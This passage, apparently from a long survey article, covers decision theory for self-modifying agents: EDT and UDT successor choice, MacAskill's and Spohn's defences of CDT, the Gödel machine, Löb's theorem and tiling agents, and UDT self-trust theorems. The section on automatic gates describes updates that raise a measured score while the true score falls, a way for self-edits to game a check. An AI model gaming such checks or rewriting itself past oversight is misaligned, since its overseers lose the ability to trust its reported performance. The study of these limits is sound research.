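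Alice calculates differently, because she believes that her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob will deploy or what that program will do. Let $c$ be the probability that Bob's side sends the $10. Deploying the updateless program is worth $10 × $c$ − $1, and deploying the program that never pays is worth $10 × $c$, so she deploys the one that never pays and saves the dollar.

Both calculations use conditional probabilities, and neither depends on anything Alice has observed. They differ because Alice's choice of program and the program's payment are correlated with different events. If Alice thought deploying a program that pays would raise the chance of receiving $10 by more than ten percentage points, she would deploy it. The program would then pay because of Alice's correlation with Bob's side, regardless of its own correlations.

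Finnveden's analysis depends on a "no prediction" assumption. Alice's choice can be correlated with Bob's because they reason in similar ways, but nothing she does can change what he believes about her. He doesn't see which program she deployed or any other trace of her choice. Without this assumption the result can reverse. If each side could see what the other had deployed, the updateless program would be much better than one that never pays. The assumption also excludes the blackmailer, who acts on a forecast. Finnveden only suspects that the result extends beyond the example, and doesn't offer a complete algorithm for the successor.

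Still, the analysis gives some idea of what this successor would want to know. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice pays, the probability that Bob makes the corresponding choice rises by 0.5, but the probability that Carol does so doesn't change. Bob's choice is evidence about Carol's in the same way, and Carol's about Alice's. Sending money to Bob is evidence that he will send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. Sending it to Carol is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so she can expect to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Each of them therefore helps the person who can influence them in this sense, rather than the person they can influence.

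Suppose that for $0.10 each can find out whether one of these links is complete or absent, and that each link has an even chance of being complete. Alice could check her own link to Bob and send money only if it is complete. But Bob, reasoning in the same way, would then check his own link to Carol and send Alice money only if that was complete too. Her expected gain would be 0.25 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.15. She does better to check whether Carol can influence her, and send money only if Carol can. Bob then checks whether Alice can influence him, and sends her money whenever she can. Her expected gain is then 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90.

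An EDT agent would therefore want its successor to investigate who could have influenced the parent. In that calculation, the successor must ignore what the parent actually chose. Once it takes the parent's choice as given, nobody else's choice affects the probability of that choice, so the successor no longer has a reason to help anyone.

Finnveden's argument may also count against updateless EDT. A commenter in an online discussion of UDT suggested that an updateless agent choosing its successor is in Alice's position. Its choice now and its successor's choice later are different events, and the agent's prior may correlate them with different things. From the first agent's point of view, a successor that acts on the later correlations will make sacrifices that gain nothing.

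Demski replied that the question is when UDT agents would keep their rule, not whether they always would. The problem would not arise if choosing an act and programming a successor to perform it were assumed to have the same correlations. Theorems about updateless agents need assumptions of this general kind. The commenter agreed that this assumption would probably be enough but thought it a strong one. A person deciding what to program into an AI might be correlated mainly with other people, while a far more capable AI making the corresponding choice a thousand years later might be correlated mainly with other such AIs. Demski thought it would still count in UDT's favor if, without the assumption, UDT agents at least chose a sensible successor.

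### Whether wanting to change shows a defect

A decision rule can be defective even if its followers would not replace it. CDT's successor would keep its own rule, yet it still gives in to a blackmailer who has the agent's original code. It is disputed whether a rule must be defective if its followers would prefer to replace it.

Two-boxers can extend their reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality to cover self-rewriting. If someone paid enough for a false belief, it would be rational to take a pill that caused it. In the same way, it can be rational to become a person who will choose irrationally. The edit is a good act with good effects, but it doesn't follow that the choices it leads to are good.

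Derek Parfit gave this position its best-known defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory instead, and he argued that this doesn't show the theory to be false. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence is not. However, the example is less favourable to CDT than it looks, because the man wouldn't need the drug if the robber could tell that he would never give in to a threat.

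The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that in Newcomb's problem you should commit yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. But on his view, committing turns your later self into an automaton that carries out your plan without deciding anything, so the benefits of committing don't show how someone who still has a decision to make should decide. This description fits a self-editing agent less well than a person who has removed her own ability to choose, because the agent's successor still weighs its beliefs and options, though by a different rule.

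In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill states the two-boxer's position more generally. He is criticizing functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is what someone should follow when choosing. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thought of nothing else would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about developing pieces. Similarly, CDT could be the correct standard for acts even if nobody should use it to make decisions.

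MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, which he calls global CDT. On this view, the right act or disposition is the one with the best effects. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act, but a disposition to cooperate may still be the right one to have if others can recognise cooperative people or will offer them more chances to cooperate. He doesn't think this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different things.

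Global CDT explains why a CDT agent would edit itself even if CDT is right about acts. But it doesn't recommend a better successor, because the disposition with the best effects from noon onwards is the one a CDT agent would install at noon. That successor still takes both boxes when the forecast is based on information from before noon.

MacAskill also gives a case that counts against the other side. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. You will never meet another predictor or person. CDT and EDT agents take the right box and lose $100. Under the theory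 that MacAskill criticises, you should take the left box, even though you will burn to death.

Before the prediction, however, committing to take the left box looks like an excellent choice, because it saves $100 in almost every case and carries a risk of death of only one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who values their life at less than $10<sup>26</sup> would make that commitment, and so would a CDT agent that could edit itself at that point. So if a wish to self-modify showed that the agent's later choice was mistaken, taking the right box would be a mistake, even with the bomb in plain view. Some people accept that conclusion, but anyone who can't has a reason to doubt the inference in other cases as well as this one.

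The 2026 essay on commitment theory tries to make the conclusion easier to accept by no longer calling the choice "rational". It proposes that decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. An agent that takes the left box is then honoring its earlier self's commitment, without claiming that this is the best choice in the circumstances. The essay also argues that global CDT can't handle surprises. If someone first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed against her, no disposition she adopts then can win her the prize, but a general commitment made earlier would cover the case. Dai objected in a comment that this gives up too much, and that before people agree to make their future selves irrational, they should rule out a better account of rationality on which one simply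 does what is rational every time.

Spohn tries to give such an account without leaving CDT. For decades he accepted the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, but in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* he rejects it as self-pity. His revision separates a decision from the act that carries it out. In the usual causal picture, the act influences how much money the agent gets but not the forecast. Spohn adds the decision as an earlier event, made up of the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. If the decision causes both the act and the forecast, then an agent who chooses between decisions by their effects should decide to take one box.

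He first applies this to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin at noon the next day, and a brain scan will check whether you do. By noon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, you can't form the intention. Spohn answers that a real decision includes a refusal to reconsider. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and the $10,000 is worth a few hours of feeling sick.

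Under the revision, an agent can't always treat an act as evidence of good news. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Spohn says that someone with the desire may as well smoke. If instead the desire caused cancer, it would be irrational to have the desire, and so to smoke.

Newcomb's problem is harder because the agent may not hear about the boxes until after the forecast. Spohn has to say that the agent was committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and that deliberating reveals this commitment. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which someone can hold for years without ever considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. It also limits how much the revision can help with stability, because two copies that have yet to decide still don't cause each other's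 decisions. The revised theory therefore recommends cooperation only if the commitment was in place before the copying.

Demski rejects the claim that an act and the disposition behind it must be judged separately. Replying to MacAskill, Demski argued that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. For the bomb case, this means describing the whole process, including the far more common runs in which an agent disposed to take the left box finds it empty. Demski would then judge an agent by how well it does across that process, using the probabilities that define the problem.

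In 2026, Demski developed this into a definition. A decision problem takes a decision procedure as its input and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. It can apply the procedure to several situations, as a predictor does, and the better procedure is the one with the better average outcome. By this standard, taking one box is the better procedure in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill could accept that and say that it concerns dispositions. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. On this view, a theory gives bad advice if it recommends a disposition but condemns the acts that express it.

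The definition also excludes some supposed counterexamples. Suppose every agent in a population follows CDT, likes smoking and therefore smokes. Then the problem's correlation between smoking and the cancer gene doesn't hold for these agents, because those without the gene smoke too. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens to agents using that procedure. If a problem isn't calibrated for a procedure, the procedure's choice there doesn't count against it.

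This gives some support to the inference from self-modification, because an agent that wants to overrule its own later choices has the kind of internal conflict that Demski objects to. But it doesn't show that UDT is right, for at least two reasons. One is that calibration can mean different things. If an agent's beliefs need only match the prior, conditional on what it seems to observe, then a predictor may consult it about a situation that never occurs, and UDT does best. Under a stricter version, an agent that might be inside the predictor's simulation must know that it might be. An agent that updates on its observations can then often make the same choices as a UDT agent. Demski prefers the first version because it covers more problems, but concedes that the two may be equally general.

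The other reason is that agents may disagree about what their decisions have in common. An agent could care only about the world it actually lives in, and treat a coin flip as settling which world that is. Demski allows that such an agent might refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being in conflict with itself. UDT also requires a prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs. Someone has to decide what that prior should contain, including which mathematical facts it should already take as known.

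## Trusting a successor by proof

In the examples so far, an agent choosing a successor knew what each candidate would do. The CDT agent knew that one candidate would take one box and another would take both. But a successor is usually built to find good actions its parent can't, so the parent has to approve it without knowing what it will choose. A cautious parent might act, or accept a rewrite, only after proving that the result meets its goal.

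### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known design of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has found a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. The machine starts with axioms about its hardware, environment, utility function and program. While one part of the program deals with the environment, another looks for a proof that switching to a new program now is better than carrying on. Carrying on includes searching further, so such a proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite.

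Suppose a machine gets one unit of utility for every delivery route it plans. It plans 10 an hour and has 100 hours left. It finds a program that would plan 15 an hour but take two hours to install. Switching now is worth 98 × 15 = 1,470, and never switching is worth 1,000. If the machine can also prove that no program plans more than 15 an hour, it has nothing to gain by waiting, since a switch one hour later would be worth at most 10 + 97 × 15 = 1,465.

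A rewrite that only speeds up a routine is comparatively easy to approve, because the machine can try to prove that the new code returns the same answers. A new version of the part that searches for proofs and acts on them is harder to approve, because the machine has to show that acting on anything the new version later proves will turn out well.

### Approving acts one cannot foresee

A parent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. For example, the programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, or they could play as well as it does, but they can check the code that generates the moves and show that all of them will be legal.

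Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what this requires of a proof-based agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose that parent and successor both rely on a formal system $T$, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ has a proof of $\varphi$", and $\text{Safe}(a)$ for "if the successor does $a$, the goal is met". By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove, for every act $a$, that

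$$\text{the successor does } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$$

The parent wants to conclude that any act the successor performs is safe. To get there, it needs one more step:

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Safe}(a)$$

If the successor submitted each proof before acting, the parent could check it line by line and wouldn't need this step, but it would then have to approve every action itself. To let the successor act alone, the parent has to accept the step in advance for proofs that neither of them has found yet. This seems a small requirement, since the parent already acts on proofs in $T$.

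### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it is too much to ask. His theorem applies to any formal system $T$ that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and whose proofs a computer can check. If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. In other words, a system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway. $T$ can also prove the theorem about itself:

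$$\Box(\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \rightarrow \Box\varphi$$

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$", or $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$. Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers guarantees that such a sentence exists. The proof then assumes that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

1. By the definition of $L$, $T$ proves $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$.
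2. $T$ can also prove that it has this proof, and that it can combine proofs. So it proves $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
3. If there is a proof of $L$, $T$ can check it, so $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\Box L$. With step 2, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
4. By the assumption, $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
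5. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has proved $L$.
6. $T$ can therefore prove $\Box L$, and step 4 then gives $\varphi$.

For example, let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". Then $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that $T$ doesn't prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that $T$ is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

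Now suppose the parent could prove $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$ for every act. It could then prove that every act is safe, including flooding the building. If it could also prove that flooding the building is unsafe, its system would be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. A consistent parent can accept the step only for acts it can already prove safe, so it can't approve a successor for being better at finding proofs. (The same theorem causes trouble for an agent that tries to prove what would follow from each of its own acts.)

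### A weaker system in each generation

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with the added axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ with the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. A parent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in $T_2$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T$. The last agent in the chain can approve only successors with a system weaker than $T$.

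Starting with a system higher in the sequence only delays the end. One can define a system that proves all of $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$ trustworthy, but an agent using it still has to give its successor some particular system. If it picks $T_{1000000}$, there are a million generations left. Extending the sequence further into the infinite doesn't prevent this, because the systems are indexed by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

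Each generation also loses some ability to solve problems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that can grow new ones after each cut. The monster eventually dies whichever heads the player cuts. PA can prove this for monsters of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA plus the axiom that PA's theorems are true can prove it for all heights. A successor restricted to PA might therefore have to reject an act that its parent could have proved safe.

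### Two devices from the 2013 paper

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways to avoid this decline. One reverses the sequence of systems, so that $T_0$ has an axiom stating that $T_1$ is sound, $T_1$ has one stating that $T_2$ is sound, and so on forever. The simplest form of this fails because $T_0$ can convert any of its own proofs into a proof in $T_1$ by raising every index by one, and so ends up proving its own soundness.

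To prevent this, they made each axiom conditional on a statement about a number $n$ that $T$ can verify for every particular $n$ but can't prove for all $n$ together. Their example is "$n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard system of set theory. The conversion then fails, and each system can justify trust in the next without any loss of strength. However, $T_0$ also proves that some $n$ encodes such a proof. An agent using it would believe that set theory is contradictory, which mathematicians have no reason to think.

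The other device, parametric polymorphism, comes from Benja Fallenstein. It adds a symbol κ to the system, which stands for some whole number, but the axioms never reveal which. Instead of "if I can prove this, it is true", the system has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi[\kappa - 1]\big)$$

where $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with κ replaced by κ − 1. A proof therefore establishes slightly less than it appears to.

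Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a reactor cool for the next κ minutes. Its successor takes over in one minute and will act only on proofs that the reactor will stay cool for κ minutes from then. The agent can rely on only κ − 1 of those minutes, but it controls the first minute itself, so if κ is positive it can still prove that the reactor will stay cool for the full κ minutes. The successor can reason about its own successor in the same way, using the same proof system.

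Under this design, the agent never proves that the reactor will stay cool forever. Someone outside the system can see that κ could be any number and infer that the reactor will stay cool for any chosen length of time, but the agent can't make that inference. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe something about κ.

According to a reply in a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agent never learns anything about κ and can always approve a successor of its own kind, so no later agent will discover that κ is small and be unable to build an equal.

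Researchers at MIRI also looked for environments in which a proof-based agent could safely build others like itself. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that agents can do this in causal graphs with a particular structure, which simplified the conditions of his earlier result with Fallenstein. These agents are "meliorizers", which try to improve on a fallback policy. They are more ambitious than satisficers but don't look for the best policy.

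*New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), MIRI's announcement of the 2013 paper, says that the paper's methods show one can avoid the obstacle, but that they only partly resolve the underlying puzzles about rational self-trust.

### Accepting oneself without proving oneself safe

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), by the pseudonymous author cousin_it, reduces the problem to two questions. A program X must answer whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it and every program in every chain of accepted successors say yes to the chocolate, and a loser otherwise. X can look up whether PA proves any given statement.

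X could win by refusing all successors, but then it could never improve. If it accepted only exact copies of itself, it would reject a copy with one harmless change. A natural alternative is to accept Y only if PA proves that Y is a winner. This program wins too, but it rejects its own copy, because to prove that the copy is a winner, PA would have to prove that its own proofs about winners are correct.

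The construction uses an idea from the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. If each program cooperates whenever PA proves that the other will, they both cooperate. This is because PA can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem, which is elsewhere an obstacle to trust, here guarantees that such a proof exists.

A careless version of the idea creates far too much trust. Suppose X accepts Y whenever PA proves the statement $I$, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". If PA proves $I$, then X accepts Y. By definition a winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and $I$ is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box I \rightarrow I$. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $I$. This holds for any Y, so X accepts every program.

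The version that works counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Löb's theorem no longer makes everything acceptable, because X accepting Y shows only that Y is at most one step closer to losing than X. X accepts its own copy, since a program can't lose in fewer steps than itself, and it also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

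X is a winner if PA proves only true statements. X accepts the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Then no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two, and so on. But this argument relies on the soundness of PA, which PA can't prove. People who trust PA can conclude that X is a winner, but X accepts its copy without establishing that the copy is a winner. The author was unsure how far the construction would generalise.

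James Payor works through another way to get a program to accept itself in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), and notes that someone called Giles had proposed it 13 years earlier. Payor calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good. A program that accepts only provably good successors meets this definition almost by construction, so it can prove that it is good and accept its copy. The program shows that a proof will exist whenever it accepts a successor, without showing that all such proofs are correct.

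The drawback is much the same as in the 2017 construction, because one has to trust the proofs to conclude that a program that is "good" in this sense starts a chain of programs that all take the chocolate. The rule is also brittle. It rejects a program that accepts a successor on finding a proof that *there is a proof* that the successor is good, though anyone who trusts the proof system would consider that program safe. Payor suspected that these difficulties arise because current formal systems don't properly account for self-knowledge.

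### Changing the logic of belief

Philosophers and game theorists often model an agent's knowledge and beliefs with axioms, without specifying how it finds proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem causes trouble here too. It holds for a belief operator $B$ under four conditions:

- The agent can consider self-referential sentences like $L$.
- If it believes $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ and believes $\varphi$, it believes $\psi$.
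- If it believes $\varphi$, it believes that it believes $\varphi$.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.

The most common logic of belief meets the last three conditions and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. Since this is a theorem of the logic, the agent believes it. This belief is equivalent to "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem the agent believes that 0 = 1. Similarly, the standard logic of knowledge has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false.

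Excluding self-referential sentences avoids the contradiction, but Ahrenbach objects that people understand such sentences perfectly well. He also keeps the principle that knowledge implies truth. He presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction by relaxing the standard axioms. The third condition, which rules out beliefs an agent doesn't know it has, is an obvious one to relax.

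This may suit people, who often don't know what they believe, but it is less help to a program that acts on proofs in a system like PA. The program can always check that a proof is valid, so the corresponding condition holds in the system and a designer can't drop it.

### Limits on any automatic check

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based parent from approving some safe successors. Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic check, proof-based or not, could get every case right. They call the check a gate. It receives a current program $p$ and a proposed replacement $q$, and must always stop and answer yes or no. A score $J$ measures how good a program really is. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

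No gate is both. The proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that one can write a program that uses its own code as data. Let $p$ be a program that scores 0, and let $q$ be a program that runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q \end{cases}$$

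The program $q$ is no better than $p$ if the gate accepts it, and an improvement if the gate rejects it.

Requiring the gate only to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one doesn't help. Moser and colleagues construct a list in which one program scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other entry is a copy of $p$. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. If such a gate erred at most a third of the time on every input, running it on all possible coin tosses and taking the majority verdict would give a gate that never erred. Hiding the gate's code might keep anyone from writing the program that defeats it, but that program would still exist.

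As the paper acknowledges, this result is close to Rice's theorem for a gate that judges single edits. The result also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a gate will fail often on the edits it actually receives.

Requiring proof that an edit is an improvement rules out every bad edit if the proof system is sound, but it also rules out infinitely many good ones. To prove that an edit improves on a program that runs forever, one must prove that the old program will never output 1, and no proof system can do this for every such program. The Gödel machine has the same limitation.

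Both guarantees are possible if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and scores only what each program does within a time limit, because it can then test every proposal. The program that reverses the gate's verdict is harmless here, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would exceed the time limit.

However, the gate now guarantees only that the measured score rises. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original program does all of them correctly but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another:

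| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This seems a more practical worry than a program written to contradict its own evaluator. It can arise from a test that overlooks something of value, even without an adversary or self-reference. Requiring proofs wouldn't prevent it if the proofs were about the measured score.

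Despite these limits, programs can improve themselves, and a gate can be reliable for a restricted class of edits. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss in the example, though it is unknown how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the testing schedule. The theorems cover only fully automatic checks, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though that person may still judge incorrectly.

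### Giving up certainty

MIRI studied proof-based agents because they seemed the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, though it never expected real agents to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The usual model of a rational agent, expected utility maximisation, did not include such reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had extended their methods to expected utility only very crudely.

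There was already reason to think that probabilities might make the problem easier. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles. The usual proof breaks down because it repeatedly combines $A$ with $A \rightarrow B$ to get $B$. If $A$ and $A \rightarrow B$ each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of $B$ may be only 0.8, and further steps can reduce the probability more. So an agent can strongly trust its own conclusions without becoming certain of everything.

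A commenter on Payor's post suggested allowing each successor a small, provable chance of failure. If that chance were always 1%, a chain of 100 successors would have a 37% chance of staying safe. If the chance of failure started at 1% and halved with each successor, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the chain became.

Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. Probabilistic results look strong enough to Demski without such suspicious-looking devices, and maximising expected value seems a better description of how agents behave. Demski would prove that a system as a whole has certain properties and keeps them under reasonable assumptions, rather than require a proof that each act is safe. Demski would then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. The expected-utility results also need assumptions, including some about how well an agent's separate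 choices fit together. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

Payor is less convinced that probabilities make the difference, and expects that logic could do anything they can do here once some missing pieces are found. Payor also asks why an agent should trust its probabilities on questions of safety. A parent that estimates a 1% risk for its successor still needs a reason to trust that estimate.

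## Conditions under which an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself

An agent that maximises expected utility can leave its successor alone without proving it safe, as long as it expects that no available edit would do better. Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the chance. The two agents may be a person and a machine, or the same agent at different moments. Trust also depends on which edits are available, since an agent may gain nothing by changing any one of its later responses but a lot by changing several together.

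Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about updateless agents that trust themselves in this sense, each under different assumptions.

### One response at a time, or a whole policy

Dai's original rule from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which researchers now call UDT 1.0, chooses responses singly. On seeing $o$, the agent returns

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o} E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

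where $A_o$ is the set of actions open to it on seeing $o$, and $p$ is the prior. The condition "$\pi^*(o) = a$" stands for the agent's own supposition "I do $a$ on seeing $o$", which it can consider as long as it doesn't already know what it will do. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which instead picks the policy with the highest expected utility and then follows it.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the two calculations. A UDT 1.0 agent takes its input and asks, for each possible output, how likely each course of events would be if it returned that output to that input. A UDT 1.1 agent ignores the input at first, asks the same question about every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and picks the best mapping. After that it only has to look up its response and never needs to calculate another expected utility.

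Demski and colleagues show the difference with a game. Someone offers the agent a red button and a green button. After the agent presses one, they erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second try, and offer the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

Let $g$ be the probability a UDT 1.0 agent gives to pressing green on the other try, whatever it presses on this one. Green is worth $10g$ dollars and red is worth $5(1 - g)$ dollars, so the agent presses green only if $g$ is above 1/3. If $g$ is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The agent presses red on both tries for the same reason and ends up with $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies and presses green both times, which pays $10.

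UDT 1.0 would also get this right if nobody told the agent which try it was on. The agent would then have only one observation to respond to, so a single response would determine both presses, and it would be comparing $10 with $5.

An agent can make this mistake even if it plays only once. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects its simulated self to take the $10 may do the same, while a UDT 1.1 agent always takes the $20.

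### Treating edits as actions

To study self-modification, Demski and colleagues add actions that change how the agent will respond to other observations. They call a pair $(o, a)$ a policy-point, and a policy contains that point if it assigns $a$ to $o$. Each self-modifying action $a$ has a set $\text{mod}(a)$ of policy-points that it forces into the policy. It also has a double, $\hat a$, which looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, the double is the robot pretending to do so.

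Suppose the agent in the button game has a third option on its first try, which is to press green and rewire itself to press green on the second try too. Call this option "wire". It forces one policy-point, (second try, green). Now take the policy of wiring on the first try and pressing red on the second. The agent will never carry out the second part, because the wiring overrides it. To find out what the agent will actually do, replace the edit with its double, and replace the planned response with the forced one:

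$$\text{elim}(\pi, o, a)(o') = \begin{cases} \hat a & \text{if } o' = o \\ a' & \text{if } (o', a') \in \text{mod}(a) \\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Repeating this step until no edits are left gives the effective policy, $\text{eff}(\pi)$. In the example, the effective policy is to press green while pretending to rewire, and then to press green again. Since an effective policy contains no edits, $\text{eff}(\text{eff}(\pi)) = \text{eff}(\pi)$.

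Every policy must have exactly one effective policy, which limits the edits the model can include. If two edits forced different responses to the same observation, the effective policy could depend on which one came first. If edits could force further edits in a circle, applying them would never end.

This model simplifies real self-modification in three ways. The agent edits its responses directly, whereas a real program edits its source code, which then changes its responses. An edit also can't depend on the existing policy, so the model can't represent an instruction such as "swap red and green everywhere". And every edit is certain to work.

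### Choosing the whole policy

Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, and its only assumption is policy fairness. Two policies with the same effective policy must have the same expected utility:

$$\text{eff}(\pi_1) = \text{eff}(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1) = E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2)$$

This formalizes Yudkowsky's condition that payoffs may depend on what an agent does but not on how it came to do it. An environment could fairly punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could otherwise punish any agent that kept its rule.

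According to Theorem 1, a UDT 1.1 agent in a fair world never strictly prefers a policy that contains an edit. For any policy $\pi_m$ with an edit, the effective policy $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$ contains no edits. Because $\text{eff}(\text{eff}(\pi_m)) = \text{eff}(\pi_m)$, the two policies have the same effective policy, so by policy fairness they have the same expected utility. In the button game, for example, wiring and then pressing green is worth $10, and so is pressing green twice without wiring.

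Policy fairness fails whenever thinking lowers the agent's payoff. If the agent spends $1 on electricity to work out its second press, and a hard-wired press uses none, hard-wiring the press is worth $1 more, although an observer would see the same two presses either way. This exception is common because every real agent uses resources to compute.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with Theorem 1 for a different reason. One calculation settles all the agent's responses, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. Building a powerful agent that works like this also isn't feasible. With 30 yes-or-no questions to answer, an agent has 60 responses to evaluate but more than a billion policies. It has to leave some of the work until a question comes up, and a result about trust should allow for that (the Vingean principle). UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it evaluates each response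 without knowing what the others will be.

### Choosing one response at a time

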